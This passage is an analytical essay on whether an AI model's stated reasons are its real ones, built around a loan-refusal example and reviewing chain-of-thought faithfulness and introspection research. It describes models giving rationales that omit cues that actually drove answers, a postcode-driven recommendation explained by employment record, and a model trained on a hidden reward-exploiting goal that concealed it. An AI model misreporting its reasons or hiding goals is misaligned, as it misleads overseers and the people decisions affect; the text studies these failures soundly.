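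People often give an explanation when they are asked for evidence. *Tras la diferencia entre argumentación y explicación* (Gascón 2023) describes a study in which the psychologist Deanna Kuhn asked 160 people what causes prisoners to reoffend, children to fail at school and people to be unemployed, and then how they knew. Only 39% to 48%, depending on the topic, gave genuine evidence. Most of the others told a plausible story about how the cause might produce the effect. One participant, who blamed reoffending on a lack of support after prison, argued that people with no one to guide them may go wrong and end up back inside. Gascón also reports later experiments by Brem and Rips, in which 42% of participants still argued with explanations when they knew they had evidence available. An adviser would be used to hearing this kind of answer from people, and so might not notice that it left the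 question open when a model gave it.

The model might instead vouch for itself by replying that it has reviewed its reasoning and that the employment record was decisive. In an example from Bex and Walton, a bank manager asks Smith for a credit reference, and Smith says that his friend Jones will vouch for him. When the manager asks how the bank can know that Jones is trustworthy, Smith gives his own assurance. The manager still has only Smith's word, and needs someone independent of both men to vouch for Jones. The adviser who doubts the model's account of itself is in the same position if the only support for that account is another statement by the model about itself.

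Serge's own argument is better than any of these because it appeals to a pattern that Fran could check against his other exams. The model could argue similarly by replying that it turns down applicants with records this short. Even if it doesn't say so, it may be committed to something close to this. In a system by Walton and Krabbe that Prakken reviews, anyone who gives an argument is also committed to the unstated step from the reasons to the conclusion, and the other party may challenge that step. The adviser could then bring up the client two streets away who had the same eight-month record but was recommended for approval. This is an advantage of arguing over explaining, but only if the adviser has such a client. The pattern could also hold for most applicants and still not account for this one, just as Serge could be bad at exams when tired but have failed this one because he didn't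 study.

### How a "yes" changes its meaning

None of this argument took place in the original conversation. Suppose that a month later the lender's compliance officer reads the transcript and wonders whether the short record was the reason. This is the first doubt anyone has raised about the causal claim.

The officer finds the adviser's remark "that makes sense" and notes that the adviser agreed with the stated reason. The note turns a positive response into a concession. Under Bex and Walton's rules, the adviser was committed only to the fact that the model had recommended declining, but the officer has now added the causal claim. Both parties therefore appear to be committed to that claim, which is the condition for a proponent to win in pure persuasion. On paper, the model has won a dispute that had not started when the adviser spoke, without answering a challenge or giving an argument.

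The officer might have reached the same result if the adviser had said nothing. Prakken's system has a current winner at every stage, and a claim that nobody has answered counts as winning. This rule makes sense in a debate, where the other side is looking for weaknesses, but much less sense in a conversation where the other side didn't know there was anything to contest.

The officer could avoid the mistake by asking the adviser what they had meant. Bex and Walton recommend much the same for ambiguous questions. In their example, Allen says that some old warehouses are architecturally valuable, and Beth asks why they are so valuable. She may doubt that they are, or she may agree and want to know what makes them so. If the context does not show which she means, someone has to ask her.

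Now suppose the adviser did challenge the causal claim, the model defended it, and the adviser then explicitly conceded that the short record was the reason. The officer's note would be accurate, but the concession would establish only what the parties are committed to. The recommendation would still depend on the postcode. The adviser may have conceded because they ran out of arguments, which is fairly likely when someone is arguing about the inner workings of a system they cannot inspect.

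A retraction would be no more informative. If the adviser had wrongly suspected that the applicant's age was the reason, and had pressed the point until the model withdrew its claim about the employment record and cited age instead, the adviser would have won the dialogue, but the new account would be as unfaithful as the old one.

### Whether explanation and argument can be kept apart

The discussion so far assumes that explaining and arguing are different activities, but several philosophers think the difference is less clear than textbooks suggest. One of them, S. N. Thomas, dropped the distinction from his own textbook because he found so many passages that seemed to both explain and argue. The philosopher Trudy Govier responded to him in a chapter, *Reasons Why Arguments and Explanations are Different*, which she reissued with a new introduction (Govier 2018).

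Thomas's most persuasive example comes from a 1971 report on cable television, which said that the public could still choose how the medium developed, partly because powerful vested interests had not yet taken hold. This reason is evidence for a reader who doubts that the public still has a choice, and an explanation for one who already agrees. Govier accepts that the passage does both without any change in its meaning, but she denies that the same standards apply to both uses. For example, Smith's sympathy with communism is poor evidence that his account of Cuba is biased, but if we already know that it is biased, his sympathy may explain why. Conversely, a doctor's prediction that a child will catch measles can be good evidence that she will, but it doesn't explain why.

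The model's rationale is a respectable ground for caution but a wrong explanation. An adviser who judges it by the standard for grounds will therefore accept it, and may not notice that they wanted an explanation.

Gascón adds that the usual test, whether the parties already accept the conclusion, works poorly for actions. People agree that the action took place whether the speaker is explaining it or defending it. Gascón instead distinguishes reasons that justify an action, reasons that moved the person to act, and reasons that explain the action whether or not the person considered them. One reason can be all three. If a man gives his wife flowers because she is sad, her sadness moved him to act, explains the gift and makes it a kind thing to do. In the loan case, no single reason is all three.

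In *Argument or Explanation*, Dufour (2017) asks who decides whether a conclusion is accepted. If the speaker's certainty decides it, the distinction between argument and explanation becomes a matter of temperament, and "skeptics argue, dogmatics explain". If the listener decides it, whether the same words are an argument or an explanation can change with the listener. The adviser might forward the model's reply to the applicant, who has heard about the neighbour's approval and doesn't believe any of the reply. The reply would then be an explanation to the adviser and a failed argument to the applicant.

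Dufour also points out that people often have no opinion on the matter, so that reasons given to them are neither an explanation nor an argument by the usual test. Govier agrees. The adviser may well have had no opinion on the causal claim. They never considered whether the employment record was *the* reason or merely *a* reason, so they cannot have been expressing a view on that when they said "that makes sense."

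Bex and Walton rely on the usual reply to these difficulties, that the difference lies in how people use their words and not in the logical structure of their reasoning. The conference paper *Reasons* (2014) considers a similar reply, which distinguishes the acts of explaining and justifying but leaves open whether the resulting texts differ. One sentence can then both explain and justify, as the cable television passage does.

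The reply seems right, but if the difference lies in use, a transcript will often fail to show which of the two took place. Dufour observes that Thomas's hard cases all come from written documents, whose authors are not there to be asked. The compliance officer has the same problem with a transcript. Speakers can also exploit the blurred border between explanation and argument. *A Plea For A Linguistic Distinction Between Explanation And Argument* (2014) describes rhetorical moves that do this and proposes a third category, "apparent explanation". A model can produce a similar effect without any such strategy, because a reply in the form of an explanation presents the causal claim as settled. This encourages the adviser to consider whether they follow the claim before they consider whether it is true.

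Even if the critics are right that there is no clear boundary between explanation and argument, the causal claim is still a different statement from the recommendation, and agreeing that the model recommended declining gives nobody a reason to believe the causal claim. Thomas wanted to judge explanations and arguments by the same logical standards. By those standards, the model's reply is an argument for the causal claim that contains no evidence, and the adviser's "that makes sense" does not add any.

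## What makes a stated reason the actual reason

Evidence for the causal claim would have to show that the employment record caused the recommendation, not just that it would have been a good reason for it. Philosophers had already raised this problem about human action. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*, Donald Davidson (1963) pointed out that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Suppose a woman visits her lonely uncle in hospital, but only to get his signature on a cheque. His loneliness would justify the visit without explaining it. Davidson concluded that the reason that explains an action is the one that caused it. He was arguing against philosophers who held that reasons explain actions only by making them intelligible.

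In the loan case, the employment record corresponds to the uncle's loneliness and the postcode to the cheque. Davidson was writing about people, who have beliefs and desires, and a language model may have neither. But we can ask whether the employment record affected the recommendation without deciding whether the model believes anything about employment.

### Justifying, predicting and describing

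We can judge a rationale by whether it justifies the answer, predicts how the answer would change if the input changed, or describes the computation that produced the answer.

An experienced lender could judge the justification without access to the model, because it depends only on whether eight months in a job is a fair ground for caution. Judging the prediction requires more answers from the model. If the employment record was the reason, a longer record should have led to approval and a different postcode should not have. A counterfactual test checks this by changing one feature of the input, and the rationale in the loan case fails that test.

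A rationale can pass that test and still misdescribe the computation. Suppose a longer employment record would have led to approval, but only because the model treats short records as a sign of youth and recommends against lending to young applicants. The stated reason, "short employment record", would still predict the recommendation correctly. But an adviser who took it to mean that the model was assessing income stability would be wrong about the computation and would miss what may be unlawful age discrimination.

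Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that people can judge faithfulness. They also warn researchers against comparing explanations with human-written answers, since this brings in ideas about how the model *ought* to reason, and against inferring faithfulness from an explanation's usefulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would trust the nicer-looking explanations, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided.

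They also expect that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies, so they ask for faithfulness to be judged by degree. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a faithful explanation need not report every internal step, but must identify all the causally important factors and describe correctly how they relate. They set four conditions: the stated steps matter to the conclusion, the conclusion actually depends on them, the steps leave out no critical cause, and the steps are sound by standards such as logic. The last condition fits badly with the others because, as Barez and colleagues concede, a model can reason incorrectly. A faithful account of bad reasoning would have to be unsound, so soundness seems to belong with justification rather than faithfulness.

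### Planting a cue

Researchers rarely know what produced a model's answer, but they can add a cause of their own. They ask the model a question and record its answer, then ask again with a cue in the prompt that points to a different answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's stated reasons mention the cue. Most of these experiments examine the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before they answer.

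Turpin and colleagues made the method well known in 2023. In one version, they ordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often then picked whatever was in that position, and when it was wrong, they gave detailed reasoning for it. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% and that the reasoning never mentioned the ordering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested two newer models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

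*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended this experiment to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. Five of the hints were written, and the sixth only reordered the options. The written hints changed a model's answer to the hinted one in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's reasoning presented the answer as depending on the hint, and found that it did in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size.

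DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the figure from 2025. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit this time, that the judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the model may have been updated. The judge's effect on the score is easy to underestimate. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases with an automated pipeline that searched for telltale phrases and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

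| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, by the phrase-based pipeline | Acknowledged, by the Claude judge |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |

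On the professor hint, the pipeline gave the model credit in 883 cases where the Claude judge did not, while the reverse happened only twice. The methods differ because the pipeline accepts a mention of the professor even when the model doesn't say that it relied on the professor. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the pipeline and seventh under the Claude judge, so the choice of method also changes which model looks best.

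The low figure for the hint about an earlier answer may partly reflect switches that the hint did not cause. With that hint, the model switched to the target option in only 650 of 5,976 runs. It also switched in 186 runs when the options were reordered to put the target first, so a fair number of the 650 switches might have happened without the hint, in which case the model had no influence from it to acknowledge.

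One of Young's comparisons applies to the adviser, who reads the model's reply but not its reasoning. A keyword search found a sign of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young calls this suppression, but the prompt asked the models only to select an answer, not to explain it. Still, someone who sees only the final answer would usually learn nothing about the hint.

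Blunt hints may also make models look more forthcoming than they would be with a loan file. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on contested questions, such as one about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each question came with a sign of which side the user favoured. The sign appeared either in the user's message or in text returned by a software tool, and it was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. Gema and colleagues counted how often, when an answer followed the user's preference, the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it.

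All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the cue came from a tool or when they had to infer it. The difference between cues in the user's message and cues from a tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this difference by at most 7 points. A postcode on an application form resembles an email in a tool's output more than it resembles a professor's opinion at the top of the prompt.

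These figures need some caution, because the answers matched the user's preference only 43% to 58% of the time, depending on the condition. With two sides to choose from, some of those matches were probably coincidences. Gema and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping only cases where the model had been noncommittal without the cue, but a model that takes a side for some other reason will still pick the user's side fairly often.

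Even a perfect score would not answer the adviser's question, because the test covers only the causes that researchers thought to plant. A model's explanations might mention every planted hint and still omit postcodes.

### Editing the reasoning text

Another group of tests changes the model's reasoning instead of the question. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes four versions that go back to work by Lanham and colleagues (2023). The researcher cuts the reasoning short and asks for the answer, inserts a mistake and lets the model continue, replaces the text with meaningless filler such as dots, or rewords the opening without changing its meaning. If the answer depends on the reasoning, the first three changes should tend to alter the answer, and rewording should not.

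A fifth test changes the model instead of the text. Researchers train the model to forget the knowledge used in one step of the reasoning, then check whether its answer changes. This gets closer to the model's internals, but as Sun and colleagues point out, it covers only knowledge stated in the reasoning. It would not reveal that the model had used a postcode if the postcode was missing from the reasoning.

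These tests can show that a model's written reasoning plays no part in producing its answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that first gives the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without noting the change, and so reaches the right answer. Anyone who followed the written steps would have got it wrong, so the 13 must have come from something else.

Text that is *not* idle can still conceal a reason for the recommendation. Suppose the loan model had written out its reasoning first, and the postcode had led it to write that eight months in a job was far too short. That sentence might then have tipped the model towards declining. Deleting it would change the recommendation, so the reasoning would pass the test even though it concealed the postcode. These tests also cannot assess the adviser's rationale, because the model gave it after making the recommendation,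 and editing it could not change that recommendation.

### Incomplete or false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the usual reading of the planted-cue experiments. Many influences shape a model's computation at once, and a short narrative has to leave most of them out. They argue that a narrative that omits the cue may therefore be incomplete without being false.

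They first repeated the standard experiment on three small models, and at least 80% of the rationales did not mention the cue. They then ran other tests on those rationales. In many settings, more than 20% passed the filler test, meaning that replacing the reasoning with dots changed the answer. The highest rate was 60%, for one model and cue. For the same model, at least half of the rationales that could be checked passed the forgetting test.

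Next, they generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the probability that at least one of *k* responses would mention the cue. If *n* responses followed the cue and *c* of those mentioned it, the estimate is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses from *n*. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the probability came close to 0.9 with 16 responses for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. When the cue was hidden in metadata or in visual markers, the probability hardly rose with more responses. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the model was using the professor's opinion all along and sometimes had no room to mention it.

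The repeated sampling is the weakest part of Zaman and Srivastava's case. The model that judged whether a response mentioned the cue had a precision of 36%, so nearly two thirds of the mentions it reported were mistaken. If a judge wrongly finds a mention in one in ten responses that lack one, it will find at least one among 16 such responses 81% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava confirmed their filler and forgetting results on responses that contained no words from the cue, but that check does not cover the repeated sampling. The flat results for the other cues suggest that the judge's mistakes do not fully explain the finding. Either way, the adviser gets only one reply, so a franker one that might have appeared in fifteen more attempts is of little help.

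Their analysis of causal pathways is more persuasive. They measured how the probability of the cued answer changed in two situations:

- Direct effect = P(cue in the prompt, original reasoning) − P(no cue, original reasoning)
- Indirect effect = P(no cue, reasoning written under the cue) − P(no cue, original reasoning)

If the model had added the reasoning only after settling on its answer, the indirect effect would be zero. For the professor's opinion, the indirect effect differed from zero on every task for all three small models, even though the reasoning did not mention the professor. The opinion had therefore influenced the reasoning, which then influenced the answer.

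So the objection succeeds against anyone who treats the omission of a cue as proof that the reasoning played no part. But it does not show that the rationale in the loan case was accurate, because a text can transmit a postcode's influence without revealing it to the reader. A rationale that listed the employment record as one consideration among several might have been only incomplete, but the model named it as the only reason, which falsely implies that it made the difference.

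### Comparing what moves the answer with what the rationale names

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) developed a test that does not need a planted cue. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chooses between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74% of the time and cited skills, traits and age. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time, again without ever citing gender.

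To do this systematically, they have a second model list the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages or genders, and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed at a time. They put each version to the model 50 times and calculate two numbers for each concept. The first is its causal effect (CE):

CE(*x*, *C*) = the average, over the alternative values *c′* of concept *C*, of D( P(*Y* | *x* with *c′*) ‖ P(*Y* | *x*) )

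Here *x* is the original question and P(*Y* | *x*) is the distribution of the model's answers to it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, which is zero when they are the same. The other number is the explanation-implied effect (EE), which is the proportion of the model's explanations, across the original and altered questions, that present the concept as an influence. The faithfulness of the explanations for that question is the correlation between the two:

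F(*x*) = the Pearson correlation of CE and EE across all the concepts in *x*

A score near 1 means that the explanations mostly cite the concepts that affect the answer, while a negative score means that they tend to cite the ones that don't.

A simplified version for the loan case could count changed recommendations instead of comparing distributions. Suppose the lender takes 100 applications and makes a matched copy of each with one feature changed. The numbers are invented. The loan amount is included because a correlation across only two concepts cannot measure degree.

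| Feature changed | Recommendations that flip, out of 100 | Rationales that cite the feature, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 40 | 0 |
| Loan amount | 15 | 30 |
| Employment record | 5 | 90 |

The correlation is −0.91. The model cites the employment record most and the postcode least, but the postcode has the largest effect and the employment record the smallest. The employment record affects the decision for five applicants, and the stated reason may well be right for them, but the adviser's client is one of the 40.

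The comparison depends on the size of each change. Adding ten years to each employment record might flip more recommendations than adding two, and moving each applicant to a very similar postcode might flip fewer than moving them to a very different one. The lender would therefore have to choose changes of a sensible size before concluding that one feature matters eight times as much as another. The method can also miss an actual reason when the model has two grounds for declining an application, each sufficient on its own. Changing only one of them doesn't flip the recommendation, so both appear irrelevant.

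Matton and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 30 ambiguous questions designed to bring out social bias and 30 questions from medical licensing exams. The models scored 0.75, 0.56 and 0.62 respectively on the bias questions, and 0.50, 0.34 and 0.30 on the medical questions. The older GPT-3.5 scored highest on both, but the margins of error are too wide to support a ranking. Its score on the bias questions could plausibly lie between 0.42 and 1.

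One of Matton and colleagues' questions describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asks which of them is generally incompetent. All three models almost always answered that this could not be determined. The two GPT models explained that the question was ambiguous, but when the information about wealth was removed, both frequently picked one of the men. The mention of wealth had apparently led them to decline to choose, and their explanations did not mention this. In a medical question about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, Claude's answer depended most on her mental state on arrival (CE 0.32). Its explanations never cited her mental state but always cited her vital signs, which had much less effect (CE 0.07).

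A model's explanations can score fairly well even if they rarely mention an influence that matters to the adviser. On the bake sale question GPT-3.5 scored 0.72, because it usually cited the men's tasks and these did affect its answer. But their wealth affected it nearly as much (CE 0.28, against 0.37 for the tasks), and only 2% of its explanations mentioned that. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that the second model sometimes makes errors when it rewrites questions, and that the method can fail when concepts are correlated. A lender would face the correlation problem immediately, because postcodes are correlated with income and ethnicity.

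### Tracing the computation

The tests so far mostly examine a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers with access to its internal states can also try to trace how it computed an answer. Barez and colleagues describe an example from Lindsey and colleagues, who gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out several steps that ended in 4. An analysis of which internal features had influenced which others showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint, inventing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to 4. The same kind of analysis has contradicted models' descriptions of how they add numbers.

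This comes closest to the standard of describing the computation. It shows that the hint mattered and also how it entered the reasoning, which rewriting the prompt could not have shown. But it requires access that an adviser and most lenders will not have.

Information can also be present inside a model without the model using it. Zaman and Srivastava translated the internal states of their models into words and looked for traces of the professor hint in responses that never mentioned it. Words such as "professor" appeared in the translations when the model was about to state its answer and at turning points such as "however", so the hint was evidently still available to the model. But they describe this as a coarse view of how the model used the hint, and they relied on the analysis of direct and indirect effects to show causation. A trace of the postcode inside the loan model would be similarly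 inconclusive, since the model has to read the postcode whether or not it acts on it.

### How far the tests agree

If all these tests measured one underlying property, they should mostly agree about which rationales are faithful. They do agree when researchers make the same change and only measure its effect differently. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) compares three ways of scoring each intervention and finds correlations of at least 0.67. Agreement is much weaker between different kinds of test. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports that, for one model and one set of questions, a test that intervenes on the model's internal features correlated at about 0.10 with tests that edit text, 0.25 with the forgetting test and 0.30 with a measure based on internal circuits.

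Low agreement might mean that one test is good and the others are bad. To find out, researchers need cases where they already know which explanation is faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) created such cases in an earlier paper, *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, by altering the facts a model works from. They made one version of a model treat the singer Rihanna as a researcher and another treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons, so an explanation that is faithful to one is unfaithful to the other. A useful measure should give the matching explanation the higher score, which guessing would do half the time.

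None of the seven measures beat guessing on all four tasks with both models. The most reliable was the rewording test, which did significantly better than chance in five of eight comparisons. No measure did so on questions that required several steps of reasoning. The altered models may be partly responsible for these results, since on one task the alterations often seem not to have worked. Other checks are hardly more encouraging. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compares tests with its own labels for individual pieces of reasoning, using a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On logic questions, the inserted-mistake test scored between 0.06 and 0.30 for four models, and the step-removal test scored between −0.08 and 0.15. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), one measure ranked two models in the opposite order from what the researchers had expected.

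Sun and colleagues trained three small models to score better on one test at a time, then checked whether their other scores improved too. Among the four text-editing tests, the improvement carried over in 96 of 144 comparisons. But training a model to respond to inserted mistakes made it do worse on the rewording test in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because the first test rewards a model for changing its answer when the text changes, while the rewording test rewards it for keeping the same answer. Improvements from training based on the forgetting test carried over more consistently.

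A claim that a model is "70% faithful" therefore means little unless it is reported with the test used and who or what did the scoring. The disagreement is most serious for claims about the computation, which all these measures assess only indirectly. The adviser's client only needs to know whether the postcode made the difference. The lender could check this without a faithfulness score by resubmitting the application with the other postcode, repeating the test several times in case the model's answers vary.

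## Whether a model can report its own reasons

The lender can resubmit the application, but the adviser has only the model's reply. The value of that reply depends partly on whether the model knows why it recommended declining the application. Walton requires an explainer to have knowledge that the explainee lacks. A model that cites the employment record when the postcode made the difference may or may not know that the postcode did.

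### Lying and confabulation

A model may cite the employment record even though its internal state contains the information that the postcode tipped the recommendation, and that information could affect its reply. Perhaps its training discouraged any mention of postcodes. The model is then lying, or doing the closest thing to lying that a system without intentions can do.

Now suppose the model has nothing of the kind. It has only the application form and its own recommendation, and it constructs a reason that would usually go with such a recommendation. This is confabulation, the psychologists' term for explanations people make up without realising it. In Arioua and Croitoru's protocol, the honest move for this model would be to declare INABILITY.

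Lying and confabulation need different remedies. Better incentives for candour might stop a model from lying, but they would not help a model that confabulates because it has no access to its actual reasons. A confabulated reason can also be correct by luck, if the likely reason happens to be the actual one.

The adviser reads "short employment record" whether or not that was the model's actual reason. Lindsey (2026) likewise argues in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that conversation alone cannot distinguish introspection, the ability to observe one's own internal states, from confabulation. Models learn from text in which people describe their own thoughts, so they can imitate such descriptions whether or not they have access to their own processing.

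Models have concealed their goals, at least in experiments set up to produce concealment. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) mentions a version of Claude that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal, that of exploiting biases in the automated scoring used in training. The model tended not to reveal this goal when asked directly, but the researchers found traces of it in the model's internal states.

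### People who explain choices they did not make

Psychologists have long had similar doubts about people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. People readily admit this about memory. They will usually say that their mother's maiden name simply came to them, but they will explain fluently why they took a job or dislike an acquaintance.

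In one study, shoppers in a department store judged clothes laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost item about four times as often as the leftmost, whichever item was there. When the researchers asked why, the shoppers cited things like the fabric, and none mentioned position.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices by applying everyday theories about what would plausibly cause them. On this account, their explanations will be right when the actual cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. If the loan model does the same, it will cite the employment record whenever that seems a good reason to decline. The adviser shares those everyday theories, and so could have written the rationale without asking the model.

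Critics objected that some of the statistical tests behind these claims were inappropriate, and a reanalysis of one study found that participants had some access to their own mental processes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the clothing study are mistaken about what introspection should be expected to reveal. A shopper might, for instance, know that one item felt softer without knowing that its position made it feel that way.

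Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, remarked that the 1977 article was cited constantly but that no research programme had continued its work. They took up the question in experiments on "choice blindness", in which participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice while holding the photograph. In 3 of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants failed to report 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some participants justified their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had.

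*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that researchers compared the reasons people gave for real and swapped choices and found no significant difference on markers such as certainty, specificity and emotionality.

But people who say nothing about a swap may still have noticed it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran two computerised versions with 64 people and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. In the first experiment, the computer swapped 8 of 30 choices. Pupils widened more on swapped trials, including those where participants had said nothing, and participants later identified swaps that they had not reported. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people often notice the swap but hesitate to mention it. Some comparisons included few people, since only 11 participants in the first experiment had usable pupil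 data for unreported swaps.

If this interpretation is right, some of the people in these experiments knew or suspected that they were defending a choice they had not made, which is closer to lying than to confabulation. Researchers had listened to such explanations for years and classed them as confabulation, and doubts arose only after eye movements were tracked.

### How a Claude model adds 36 and 59

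For one very simple task, researchers have compared a model's account of its method with the method itself. Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The model uses parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is somewhere near 92. Another works out the last digit from the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

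When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without that guide. If so, nothing in its training required the explanation to match the method it used.

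This looks like the kind of confabulation Nisbett and Wilson described, since the model gave the reason anyone would expect and had no obvious motive for hiding the real one. The tracing does not quite rule out lying, because it shows how the model added the numbers but not whether the model had a record of that process and did not use it in its explanation. Anthropic also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts.

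### What an outsider could not have guessed

If a model can report its own reasons, its reports should contain information that an outsider could not work out from the same evidence. Philosophers call this kind of self-knowledge privileged access. People, for example, know whether they are hungry without observing their own behaviour.

A model can sometimes report correctly on itself without privileged access, by inferring the answer from its own output. Language models have a "temperature" setting that controls how randomly they choose words, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model correctly identified its own temperature after writing a sentence. But when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was. It apparently inferred the temperature from the sentence, as any reader could. *Privileged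 Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) therefore proposes comparing a model's judgement of its own temperature with the judgement of a different model that is given the same prompt and sentence. The lender could similarly give another model the loan application and the recommendation and ask it to guess the reason. If its guess is also "short employment record", the original rationale is not evidence of special knowledge.

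*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the results of such comparisons mixed. When researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's answers tracked the probabilities it assigned to those sentences no better than they tracked other models' probabilities. But Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so better than a different model trained on the same behaviour. Critics reply that this advantage could come from similarity, since models that resemble each other predict each other well and a model resembles itself most.

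The most encouraging experiment for the adviser is one by Plunkett and colleagues, which Lindsey summarises. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions by giving randomly generated weights to different attributes of the options. The models could then report these weights fairly accurately without seeing their own choices. Because the weights were random, the models could not have worked them out from an everyday theory. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that the models may have been drawing on stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing a decision as it happened. Stored knowledge could be enough for the adviser, because a model could use it to report that it gives postcodes a lot of weight, even if it could not observe how it had handled this application.

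### Injected thoughts

Lindsey tested introspection by changing a model's internal state and asking the model about it. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded the model's internal activity when a prompt mentioned the word, then subtracted the model's average activity for other words. This left a pattern that roughly represented the word's concept. Lindsey then added the pattern to the model's activity while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought.

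At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It never reported an injected thought in the 100 trials that had no injection. It had to report the injection before naming the concept, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own text. The same injections did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, which rules out a general bias towards yes.

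Another of these experiments resembles choice blindness. Lindsey asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but forced its answer to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had injected the concept of bread before the forced answer, the model was more likely to say the answer was intentional, and it invented an explanation for why bread had come to mind. Injecting the concept after the answer did not have this effect.

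The model's claim about what it had intended therefore depended on its earlier internal state, as an introspective report should, but its account of why was still made up. A loan model might likewise report correctly that it meant to recommend declining an application, but make up the reason.

Singh and colleagues doubt that the injection results show introspection. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my internal state" and "something is odd here" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model could succeed by noticing any oddity. Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic pattern, often reported these trials as injections. Even when the options included a manipulated prompt, the models could not reliably tell the two apart. *Emergent Introspection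 in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) similarly argues that models detect that something has happened without access to what it was.

These criticisms weaken the case for introspection but do not refute it. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models, and they conclude only that the existing evidence is insufficient. Like *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), they call for evidence about the mechanism that produces a report, because a report can be accurate for several reasons. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) provides some of this evidence by identifying internal components that influence whether a model reports an injection and where in the text the model locates it.

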